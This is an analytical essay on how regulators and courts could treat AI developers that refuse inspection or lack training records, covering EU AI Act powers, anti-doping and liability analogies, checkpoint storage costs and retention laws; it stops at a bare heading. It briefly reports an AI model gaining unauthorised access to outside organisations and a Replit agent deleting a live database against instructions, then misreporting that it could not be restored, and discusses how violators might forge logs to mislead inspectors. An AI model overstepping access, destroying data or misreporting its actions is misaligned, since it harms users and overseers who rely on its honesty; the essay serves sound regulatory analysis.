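Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argue that a right to silence protects innocent suspects by giving guilty ones an alternative to lying. When silence counts against them, guilty suspects lie, and a good lie resembles an innocent person's true story. Jurors know this and trust such stories less, so an innocent suspect who cannot prove a true story may be convicted. If guilty suspects can safely say nothing, many will, and the suspects who do speak become more believable. Seidmann and Stein argue that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham overlooked this effect when he claimed that only the guilty benefit from the right, because innocent people want to speak.

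In their model, the police question a suspect who doesn't know what a witness will report. The witness never lies but may confuse the crime with an innocent meeting. A guilty suspect who invents such a meeting risks naming the wrong one and exposing the lie, so he may prefer silence if the jury can't hold it against him. The right to silence protects innocent people only when the other evidence is moderately strong. If that evidence is weak, the jury acquits innocent suspects anyway, so the right helps only the guilty. If it is very strong, guilty suspects do best by confessing in exchange for a lighter sentence, so the right makes no difference.

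*The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) develops the model formally and reports that the best available data contradict competing models but not this one. One awkward fact is that roughly 80 to 90% of suspects talk to the police. *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment* (Mialon, 2005) uses a different model of criminal trials and concludes that the right to silence can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants.

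Most of this argument doesn't apply to a demand for AI records. Seidmann and Stein limit it to statements and accept that authorities may compel physical evidence, which a guilty person can't simply invent. They also accept adverse inferences outside criminal cases. They follow Bentham in assuming that innocent people rarely stay silent, but a compliant developer may stay silent to protect its model weights.

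The argument does apply to what a developer's engineers say in interviews, and it could apply to training logs if developers can forge them. Suppose inspectors treat missing logs as proof of a breach but can't tell real logs from forged ones. A violator would then do better to forge innocent logs than to admit that the real ones were gone, and the true logs of compliant developers would become less convincing. An adverse inference from missing logs is therefore safer where inspectors can check the logs they receive.

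### Assumptions that fail for AI developers

AI developers usually decide how long to keep their records, but the disclosure model treats lost records as bad luck. A developer that expects its records to look bad can adopt a short retention schedule months before the run, so that its checkpoints will be missing for what looks like a routine reason. The probability *p* then depends on the violator's plan rather than on disks and software.

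Inspectors would also have to know *p*, the share of developers who still have their records, and at present they could only guess it. Suppose they believe it is 99% when it is really 50%. They assign silent developers a quality of 0.09, so every developer with better records produces them. About 92% of the silent developers have lost their records, but the inspectors think only 10% have.

All the models also treat a developer as one person who knows whether they broke the rule. In a large company, the lawyers who turn inspectors away may not know what the training team did in those six weeks. If they would have refused whether or not the team broke the rule, the refusal reflects the company's legal habits and is no evidence of what happened in the run. The problem is greater when a government refuses on a company's behalf, because the government may know less than the company and may be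 protecting secrets unrelated to AI.

Finally, the refusal model covers only one inspection. A real developer that admits inspectors once will find it harder to turn them away next time, so it must also count the secrets it would expose on later visits. Compliant developers therefore have a stronger reason to refuse the first request than the 32 in the example indicates. A developer that has already admitted inspectors several times on the same terms has less excuse to refuse, and if it suddenly does, the inspectors can ask what has changed.

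## Refusal as an offence of its own or as proof of the underlying breach

When a developer refuses access, an authority can punish the refusal as an offence of its own, as anti-doping rules and the EU AI Act do, or treat it as proof of the underlying breach until the developer shows otherwise. The EU's new law on defective products takes the second approach, presuming that the product is defective.

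| | Separate offence | Presumption of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side must prove | A valid request and a failure to comply with it | The same, and usually also that the accusation is plausible |
| What the developer can answer | That the request was invalid, or that it had a good excuse | That too, or that no breach occurred |
| What the developer stands to lose | The penalty for refusing | Everything that follows from a proven breach |
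| Harm of an error | Punishes a developer that had a good excuse | Declares a compliant developer a violator |

In the earlier example, 400 developers refused full access. If refusing is an offence, the findings against all 400 are true, because they all refused. If refusing creates a presumption of breach, up to 240 of the findings are false, depending on how many compliant developers clear themselves.

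### How sport punishes a refused sample

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, which governs testing in most international sports, an athlete commits a violation by refusing an official's request for a sample, unless the athlete has a compelling justification. The usual ban is four years, the same as for a positive test when the athlete took the substance on purpose.

An athlete who expects to test positive therefore gains little by refusing. Arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals, also accept very few excuses. In a 2005 case, they expected athletes to give the sample whenever physically, hygienically and morally possible and to object afterwards, reasoning that athletes would otherwise always find some ground for refusing.

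An athlete can be banned for obstructing a drug test without proof of doping. In September 2018, testers took blood from the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang at his home. He disputed their credentials, and a guard broke the container of a sample with a hammer. His tests shortly before and after the incident were negative, but arbitrators banned him for eight years, partly because he had an earlier violation. A Swiss court set that decision aside because of the presiding arbitrator's tweets, and a new panel reduced the ban to four years and three months.

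Sport can be this strict because giving a sample is a small burden for an innocent athlete. Testing is routine, everyone knows the rules in advance, and a urine sample reveals no trade secrets. Very few clean athletes have a good reason to refuse, so heavy bans seldom hit them. An AI developer asked for its model weights may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, so a penalty copied from sport would be fair only if the inspectors had offered managed access.

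The separate offence also carries more stigma than its definition suggests. Sun's offence formally concerned the sample, but it is still called an "anti-doping rule violation", which much of the public will take to mean that he doped.

### What the EU AI Act punishes

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, three main powers over providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a serious large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

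Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's main duties, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, withholds access to its model or fails to carry out a corrective measure. The maximum fine is the same in each case, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives it as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million for refusing access and up to €600 million for the breach it might be hiding.

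The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover for breaking its main duties but only 1% for withholding information. The Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At the maximum rates, a platform would have to keep refusing for a year before the total reached 6%.

Refusal and the underlying breach carry the same maximum fine, but the actual fines could differ. Under Article 101, the fine must reflect the gravity of the conduct, and the Commission would have to judge the gravity of a refusal without knowing what it concealed.

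*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can cover weights, source code, the computers hosting the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have, as long as this suits the purpose of the evaluation. The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, so token access doesn't satisfy the duty.

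Some of these terms could give a compliant provider more reason to refuse. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the provider to check afterwards whether anyone had copied something. But outside experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security protocols, and the provider can challenge their independence.

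Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Every request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a provider can't easily wait for the case to expire.

The regulation doesn't let the Commission presume a breach from a refusal. It allows a similar inference from silence only on the side issue of confidentiality, where the Commission may treat information as not confidential if a company doesn't identify its business secrets when asked.

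### The first requests under the Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies under the heading "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a "simple" request but not for ignoring it. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so the Commission could fine a provider that relied on the heading and did not reply.

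OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents both companies voluntarily supplied to be insufficient. The questions followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December, there was no public report that either company had refused access or that the Commission had fined anyone under these powers.

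A provider might have a reasonable legal ground for refusing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If a provider refused on this ground, a court could decide whether the request was lawful and, if so, uphold the fine for refusing. The refusal would be much weaker evidence of an underlying breach, because a compliant company with the same legal advice might also refuse.

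The power to remove a model from the market may matter more than the fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The new procedure allows urgent interim measures before a formal case begins, if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement. Failing to give access might itself count as that infringement. If so, the Commission could keep a model off the market without inferring anything from the refusal, although it would still need evidence of the risk.

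### A presumed defect

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation claims by people who have suffered harm. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

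Suppose that a diabetic patient falls into a coma after AI software set the dose on an insulin pump. (The case is invented.) The Directive would work as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and the pump's dose history.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the software company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, for example its test results and error logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate.
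3. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.
4. The company can still rebut the presumption, most obviously by producing the logs.

The patient must also prove the harm and that the defect caused it. If the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes causation too. So a refusal can help the patient a great deal, but it doesn't settle the whole case.

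The court must consider trade secrets when deciding how much the company has to disclose. It can also protect them through a form of managed access, for instance by limiting who may read the logs or attend the hearing.

The Directive has two limits that matter for AI compliance. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so it wouldn't help inspectors who suspect an undeclared training run. Its disclosure duty also covers only evidence the defendant still has. If the software company had deleted its error logs, the presumption would not clearly apply, and the court would probably have to turn to national rules on lost evidence.

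### The presumption that the EU abandoned

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, dealt with lost evidence more directly. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant disobeyed either kind of order, the court would have presumed under Article 3(5) that the defendant had breached a duty of care, but the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

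The presumption covered only the duty that the requested evidence "was intended to prove". If a claimant had asked for records of how a company supervised its system, and the company withheld them, the court would have presumed poor supervision, but not poor training data. This limit resolves much of the problem Wigmore described when he said that an inference from suppressed evidence works "indefinitely". The Product Liability Directive is less specific, because it presumes a defect without requiring the court to say which defect the missing document would have shown.

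The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement between the governments and the Parliament, and formally withdrew it later that year. Critics had also objected that the proposal overlapped with the Product Liability Directive and would burden companies already adjusting to the AI Act. The Commission's reason and these objections were not specific to Article 3(5), and the EU had adopted a similar presumption for defective products only months before the announcement.

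### X, its algorithm and Grok

Disputes over access to AI systems have mostly involved X, Elon Musk's social network. In July 2025, Paris prosecutors investigating suspected bias and fraudulent data extraction asked X for its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts users see. ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe* reports that X refused, claiming a legal right to do so. The prosecutors had offered a secure channel to give investigators confidential access.

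That offer resembles managed access and weakens secrecy as an excuse. X also justified its refusal by saying that the prosecutors wanted two researchers hostile to X to analyse the data, but one of the two denied any involvement. A tribunal would have to establish who was going to see the algorithm before it gave the refusal much weight.

The possible penalties for ignoring such a request range from a fine to obstruction charges. The basic fine in French criminal procedure is €3,750, or up to five times that for a company, which is a trivial amount for X. The prosecutors instead used their power to search for evidence themselves. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that French police, together with Europol, searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. By then the investigation also covered Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, which had produced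 Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children.

Musk ignored a summons for 20 April. The prosecutors replied that they had "taken note", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). The phrase is close to the International Court of Justice's "formal note", but French prosecutors could also take the case further. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that they passed it to investigating judges in May. They asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If any of them did not appear, a warrant could have the same effect as being placed under formal investigation.

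Musk's absence can't stop the case, but it doesn't prove the accusations. The suspected offences that Reuters lists concern the algorithm, the data and Grok's images, and don't include the refusal of July 2025. In August 2026, the Paris deputy prosecutor Johanna Brousse was still calling for Musk to be put under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

The European Commission has treated denied access as a breach in itself. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for keeping researchers from public data that the law entitles them to study. The Commission didn't have to show what the researchers would have found. In July 2026, it accepted X's proposed measures to remedy infringements behind the fine (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still challenging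 the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September the US government applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

The Commission opened a separate investigation of Grok in January 2026, after ordering X to keep its documents about the chatbot until the end of the year. The investigation was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had a duty to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

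If that is right, the gap in the reports is itself a breach of the duty to assess risks. Like the missing arrest record in the Diallo case, it suggests that the required step never happened. It is weaker evidence that X knew what Grok would do, because X may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the law didn't require the reports to cover the chatbot.

Other authorities have penalised companies for withholding information, or restricted their services, without presuming a breach. In a dispute over payment for news content, according to heise online's *Boycotting ancillary copyright*, a Paris court ordered X to pay the news agency AFP €170,000 for not handing over data that judges had demanded. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't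 apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

### Buying silence, and convicting the innocent

A separate offence suits an authority that has little evidence beyond its correspondence with the company, because it needs to show only what it asked for and what it received. EU competition law applies the same approach to broken seals. In 2006, inspectors sealed a room at the offices of the German energy company E.ON and found the seal broken the next morning. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million without proving that anyone had removed a document, and the EU's courts upheld the fine.

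Treating refusal as a separate offence is a weak deterrent if the fine is less than a violator expects to lose from an inspection, because the violator can pay it to keep the evidence hidden. The French fine of €3,750 is an extreme case. The AI Act's 3% is a far more serious threat, but even a refusal fine as large as the fine for a breach would leave a violator some advantage. There would be no finding of a breach for a customer to rely on in a suit for damages or for other states to act on.

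A presumption removes that advantage, and in civil cases it also gives the money to the injured person instead of the treasury. But it works fairly only if innocent defendants can rebut it. Suppose half of the compliant developers that first refused access rebut the presumption by opening their models, and no violator rebuts it. After refusals of full access, 120 of the remaining 280 findings of breach would be wrong, or 43%. After refusals of managed access, 20 of 180 would be wrong, or 11%.

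How much error is tolerable depends on the consequences of the finding. In the insulin case, a mistaken presumption makes a company, which may be insured, compensate a seriously injured patient. A mistaken finding that a state hid a forbidden training run could lead to sanctions or prompt a rival to start its own. Similarly, in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions even in criminal cases, but only within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and leave the accused a real defence.

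For an AI treaty, making refusal a separate offence with a heavy penalty looks safer than presuming a breach, because it can remove most of the gain from refusing without declaring that the alleged training run took place. The case for a presumption is stronger where someone has already been harmed, only the company knows why, and a court can read the evidence in confidence.

### Who can claim the right to stay silent

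A company that develops AI can seldom withhold its logs by claiming that handing them over would incriminate it. The US Supreme Court has long held that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it held that an employee who keeps a company's records can't refuse to produce them on the ground that they would incriminate that employee. English law, however, lets companies claim the privilege.

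EU law is in between. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case about a French chemicals company, the EU's highest court held that a company must supply documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a breach, but that the Commission may not force it to admit the breach. If the same rule governs the AI Act, as seems likely, the Commission could demand six weeks of chip-usage logs and ask who had used the chips, but it couldn't compel the developer to say whether it had broken the law.

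Individuals have more protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the same court held that Italy's financial regulator couldn't punish a man for declining to give answers that might establish his own liability for an offence with punitive sanctions. It added that this right doesn't excuse some failures to cooperate, such as refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics. An AI engineer could therefore decline to answer self-incriminating questions in an interview, while the employer would still have to produce the training logs.

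In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the privilege against self-incrimination mainly protects a suspect's will to remain silent. It does not extend to material that exists independently of that will, such as documents seized under a warrant or blood samples. Checkpoints and logs look much more like such material than like testimony, but a written explanation of why the checkpoints are missing is closer to testimony.

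A right to silence doesn't always rule out an adverse inference. In *John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights allowed judges to consider a suspect's silence when the other evidence clearly called for an explanation, but not to base a conviction solely or mainly on it. In American civil cases, a court may hold even an individual's silence against them.

This privilege protects people facing punishment, and international courts don't try states for crimes, so states have no obvious counterpart to it. They invoke national security instead. In 1997, after Croatia refused to produce documents, the appeals judges of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal held that they could order a state to produce evidence, but not threaten it with a penalty. If the state disobeyed, they could formally record this and report it to the Security Council. They also rejected any blanket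 right to withhold documents for national security, and proposed closed hearings to protect real secrets. An international court would probably respond the same way to a state that refused to let inspectors see a data centre's logs.

### When using both routes punishes one act twice

An authority can fine a refusal and also count it as evidence of the underlying breach without punishing the developer twice for the same act. Suppose the penalty is €50 million for refusing access and €100 million for an over-limit run. If power readings, an engineer's testimony and the refusal together prove the run, the developer pays €150 million for two separate acts, and the refusal doesn't increase the penalty for the run.

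If the authority has almost nothing except the refusal, however, and presumes the run in order to deter others, the developer pays the same €150 million although the authority has shown only the refusal. Double punishment can also arise when the authority sets the amount. EU competition guidelines allow the Commission to raise a fine for obstruction. If an AI regulator raised the €100 million fine to €130 million for obstructing the inspection, and also charged €50 million for the same obstruction, the extra €30 million would punish that obstruction a second time.

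The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the EU's highest court applies this to fines punitive enough to resemble criminal penalties. In *bpost* (2022), a case about the Belgian postal company, the court said two authorities may pursue the same facts only if clear rules make the overlap predictable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalty fits the seriousness of the conduct. X could test those conditions if French judges and the Commission both punished it over the same Grok images.

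Compensation is less of a problem because it is meant to repair harm. The insulin software company could pay a fine for withholding its logs from a regulator and later lose to the patient on a presumption that the software was defective. In its June 2025 resolution, the nuclear agency's Board also treated Iran's failure to cooperate separately from the question of diversion.

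## What AI developers keep and what they overwrite

A missing checkpoint is suspicious only if a compliant developer would normally still have it. Developers create most training records for engineering reasons, especially to recover from crashes. The law requires them to keep few of these records, and they often delete the ones that are no longer useful.

### What a training run leaves behind

Checkpointing began as a way to protect long scientific simulations, according to *LLMTailor* (2026). After a crash, training can resume from the last checkpoint. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that a restart needs the optimizer's state, which takes up most of the checkpoint file. A developer that keeps only the weights can still run the model, but inspectors can't accurately repeat a stretch of training from them.

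How often developers save depends on how often their machines fail. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 1,294 hours of training on a cluster of 504 chips. Runs stopped abnormally 23 times, or about once every 56 hours, and each stop cost about an hour of work on average. Larger clusters fail more often. *BitSnap* (2025) gives a figure of eight crashes a day for Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Engineers balance the lost work against the time spent saving with a standard formula:

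best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

With 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval between checkpoints is 2.9 hours if each save takes 269 seconds, or 58 minutes if it takes 30 seconds. Both save times come from *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Ling-1T, a Chinese model with one trillion parameters. Its engineers cut the save time from 269 seconds to 30 and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. Faster saving therefore produces more checkpoints that the developer will later want to delete.

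A run also produces several smaller kinds of record:

- **Metric logs** track the model's error, the training speed and hardware faults. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report, on a family of open models, gives a speed of 7,700 tokens per second per chip for the version with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a trillion tokens take about 36,000 chip-hours, so inspectors can check a claimed number of tokens against the chip time.
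- **Data-order records** show which data the model saw at which step. Often they are just a list of files and the random seed that shuffled them.
- **Code versions** matter because engineers change the software during a run. Ling's engineers kept revising theirs over months of training, so repeating an early stretch would require the old version.
- **Evaluation outputs** can survive after a checkpoint is gone and show that it once existed. Ling's engineers, for example, tested checkpoints as training went on.

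Even with all of these, repeating part of the training may not reproduce the original result exactly. When Ling's engineers trained a smaller model on two kinds of chip, its measured error at each step differed between the chips by less than a thousandth on average. Inspectors would have to allow for such differences before accusing a developer of producing a false checkpoint.

### Projects that publish their checkpoints

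Some developers keep many checkpoints and publish them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) draws on four model families whose developers did this: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints from early in the training of a small OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters, one for every thousand steps from 0 to 36,000.

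These checkpoints can be used to test the method for estimating compute from step numbers. By step 36,000, the OLMo-2 model had processed about 76 billion tokens, or 2.1 million per step. Processing them took about 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations under the six-operations rule (6 × 1 billion parameters × 76 billion tokens).

The method can also go wrong when the step count restarts during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints from three stages of training, each with its own step count. The first stage ends at step 1,413,814 and the third at step 11,921. An inspector who saw only the last checkpoint and took its step number as the total for the whole run would miss more than 99% of the steps.

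Open projects show that a developer can keep a detailed record of training, but they are poor evidence of what commercial developers normally do, because open projects save checkpoints partly so that others can study them and their models are much smaller than commercial ones. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint takes 98 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion.

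### What it would cost to keep everything

The figure of 14 bytes per parameter is the sum of 12 bytes for a checkpoint and two for the copy of the weights that the model runs on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters at about 840 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter. Four of those bytes hold a precise copy of each weight, and eight hold two running averages that the optimizer uses.

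A developer saving checkpoints at Ling-1T's interval of 48 minutes would have 1,000 of them in about 33 days. For a trillion-parameter model, they would fill 14,000 terabytes. Suppose the training run cost $100 million and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, which is close to what large cloud companies have charged for ordinary storage in recent years.

| What the developer keeps | Size | Storage cost per year | Share of the cost of training |
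|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | $480 | 0.0005% |
| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | $3,360 | 0.003% |
| One full checkpoint a day | 462 TB | about $111,000 | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 full checkpoints | 14,000 TB | $3.36 million | 3.4% |

Keeping everything for ten years would cost about a third as much as the training, so it is sensible for a developer to delete most of its checkpoints. But cost is a weak reason for having none. In the example of the undeclared run, a model with 200 billion parameters would need 2.8 terabytes per checkpoint. Storing one checkpoint from each day of the six-week run would cost about $28,000 a year.

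When a developer keeps fewer checkpoints, inspectors need more compute to repeat the training between them. Repeating the training between two daily checkpoints would take 30 times as much compute as repeating a 48-minute stretch. Compression would let a developer keep more checkpoints. *BitSnap* shrinks the model's working weights 16-fold and the optimizer's state by half, which would cut a 14-terabyte checkpoint to about 6 terabytes.

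Developers publish less about how many old checkpoints they keep than about how often they save them. Common training software can delete old checkpoints automatically. In Hugging Face's Trainer library, a developer can set a maximum number of checkpoints, and the program then deletes the oldest whenever a new one would exceed that limit. With a maximum of ten and Ling-1T's saving interval, a checkpoint would last eight hours. The library keeps every checkpoint unless someone sets a maximum, so rolling deletion is a choice, even though it is routine.

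Metric logs, by contrast, take up little space. If the data centre in the example recorded the utilisation of each of its 10,000 chips once a minute for six weeks, at eight bytes a reading, the record would take less than 5 gigabytes. Storing it would cost about ten cents a month, so no developer could plausibly say it deleted such readings to save money.

### Promises to keep old models

Final weights cost little to store, so developers can more easily promise to keep them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. In January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the retirement of old models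 to the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

Anthropic made the promise partly for the sake of researchers, users and the models, not to help inspectors. The promise doesn't mention checkpoints from the middle of training, and it doesn't cover models that the company trained but never put to significant use. An undeclared training run could easily produce such a model.

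### Lawful reasons to delete

Privacy law may also require a developer to delete records. European data protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The AI Act now also lets developers use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to correct bias in some systems, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, set out this condition.

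Some business customers pay for AI services on condition that the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's replies. A provider that honours such a contract will have no usage logs for those customers, even though it hasn't destroyed any records.

Security is a more debatable reason for deleting checkpoints. Each full checkpoint contains all of the model's weights, so keeping more of them leaves more copies that could be stolen. Deleting most of them reduces that risk, but so does moving a few to encrypted offline storage.

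Authorities sometimes order deletion themselves. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models and algorithms it had built with its users' photos. A developer under such an order could not later give the models to another authority, even if it wanted to cooperate.

Each of these reasons covers only some records. Privacy can explain missing user conversations, and perhaps training data, but chip readings contain no personal data. A developer that cites one general policy for the loss of its checkpoints, chip-usage logs and evaluation results would therefore have to explain why the policy applied to all three.

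### Five ways a record can be missing

| What happened | How it might happen in the six weeks | What would usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever made the record | The software saved only part of the model each time | The software's settings |
| The software overwrote it on schedule | The program kept only the latest ten checkpoints | The settings and the latest checkpoints |
| An accident destroyed it | A storage system failed, or a script had a fault | Error messages and repair records |
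| A person deleted it | An engineer ran a delete command | A history of commands, with the account that ran them |
| An AI agent deleted it | An agent told to free up disk space chose the files | The agent's instructions and a log of its actions |

Engineers have made the first kind of loss more likely. *LayerCheck* (2026) presents a method that checks each layer of the model during training and, at most checkpoints, saves only some layers, saving the fast-changing ones more often. After a crash, it combines the latest saved version of every layer, so the restored model can mix layers from different points in training. If inspectors ask a developer using this method for the full checkpoint from step 40,000, the developer may truthfully answer that the file never existed.

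Accidental deletion can look deliberate. In December 2021, a faulty update caused a backup script that was supposed to delete old logs to delete about 77 terabytes of research files from Kyoto University's supercomputer. Without the supplier's account of the fault, an outsider would have seen only that a program with permission to delete files had deleted many of them.

Deletions by AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, are harder to classify. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore it. An agent's account of a loss therefore needs checking too.

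An engineer who tells an agent to remove every trace of a particular run is using the agent as a tool to destroy records. But an agent told only to free up space may delete the same files without anyone having wanted to hide them. Compliant developers would give that second instruction about as often as violators, so the loss alone would be weak evidence of a breach.

### What the law requires developers to keep

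The EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly preserve documents that describe a model. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must draw up, including how much compute they used for training. The EU's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

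For the most advanced models, the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after its market release. They must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years.

The AI Act also has rules on logs, which record a system's operation rather than its training. Under *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or law enforcement, must be able to record events while it operates. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems, as the appliedAI Institute notes. *Article 18* requires providers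 to keep technical documentation for ten years.

These high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU put off the first date because technical standards weren't ready. The duties for general-purpose models remain on their original schedule.

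New York and California require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, from which they may remove trade secrets and other sensitive information. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers must keep what they removed for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same rule.

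New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The version she signed in December 2025 had a stricter retention rule, which required developers to keep their safety protocols, with records of any revisions, for as long as the model was in use plus five years (Orrick, *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*, 2026).

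| Records | Minimum period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation under the EU code | 10 years after market release | Applies to signatories |
| Incident documentation under the EU code | 5 years | Applies to signatories |
| Technical documentation of high-risk systems in the EU | 10 years after market release | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Operating logs of high-risk systems in the EU | 6 months | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
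| Unredacted safety documents in California | 5 years | In force |
| Unredacted safety documents in New York | 5 years | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

### The records that these laws leave out

None of these retention rules requires a developer to keep checkpoints, optimizer states, raw training logs, data-order records, old versions of training code, or the weights of models it has retired or never released. A provider in the EU must state how much compute it used, but it can delete the chip readings that would prove the figure. The code's ten-year periods start only when a model goes on the market, so a developer that trains a model in secret and never sells it may have no such documentation to keep.

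Missing checkpoints limit what a tribunal can infer, because a lawful training run produces checkpoints but does not itself create a legal duty to keep them. In the Diallo case, by contrast, the International Court of Justice could expect paperwork from a lawful arrest because the procedure normally produces it.

The Digital Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office create such a duty in some cases. The office can now order companies to retain all data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance, and it can fine them if they don't. The order works like a preservation notice, but the power covers AI systems built on the provider's own model and those within very large online platforms or search engines. It is less clear whether the office could use the power to preserve checkpoints of a model that isn't yet part of any product.

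Ordinary bookkeeping rules may preserve better evidence of an undeclared run than the AI laws do. Tax rules generally require companies to keep invoices for several years, and bills for electricity and rented chips would at least show how much computing the developer could have done.

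## How courts tell routine deletion from deliberate destruction

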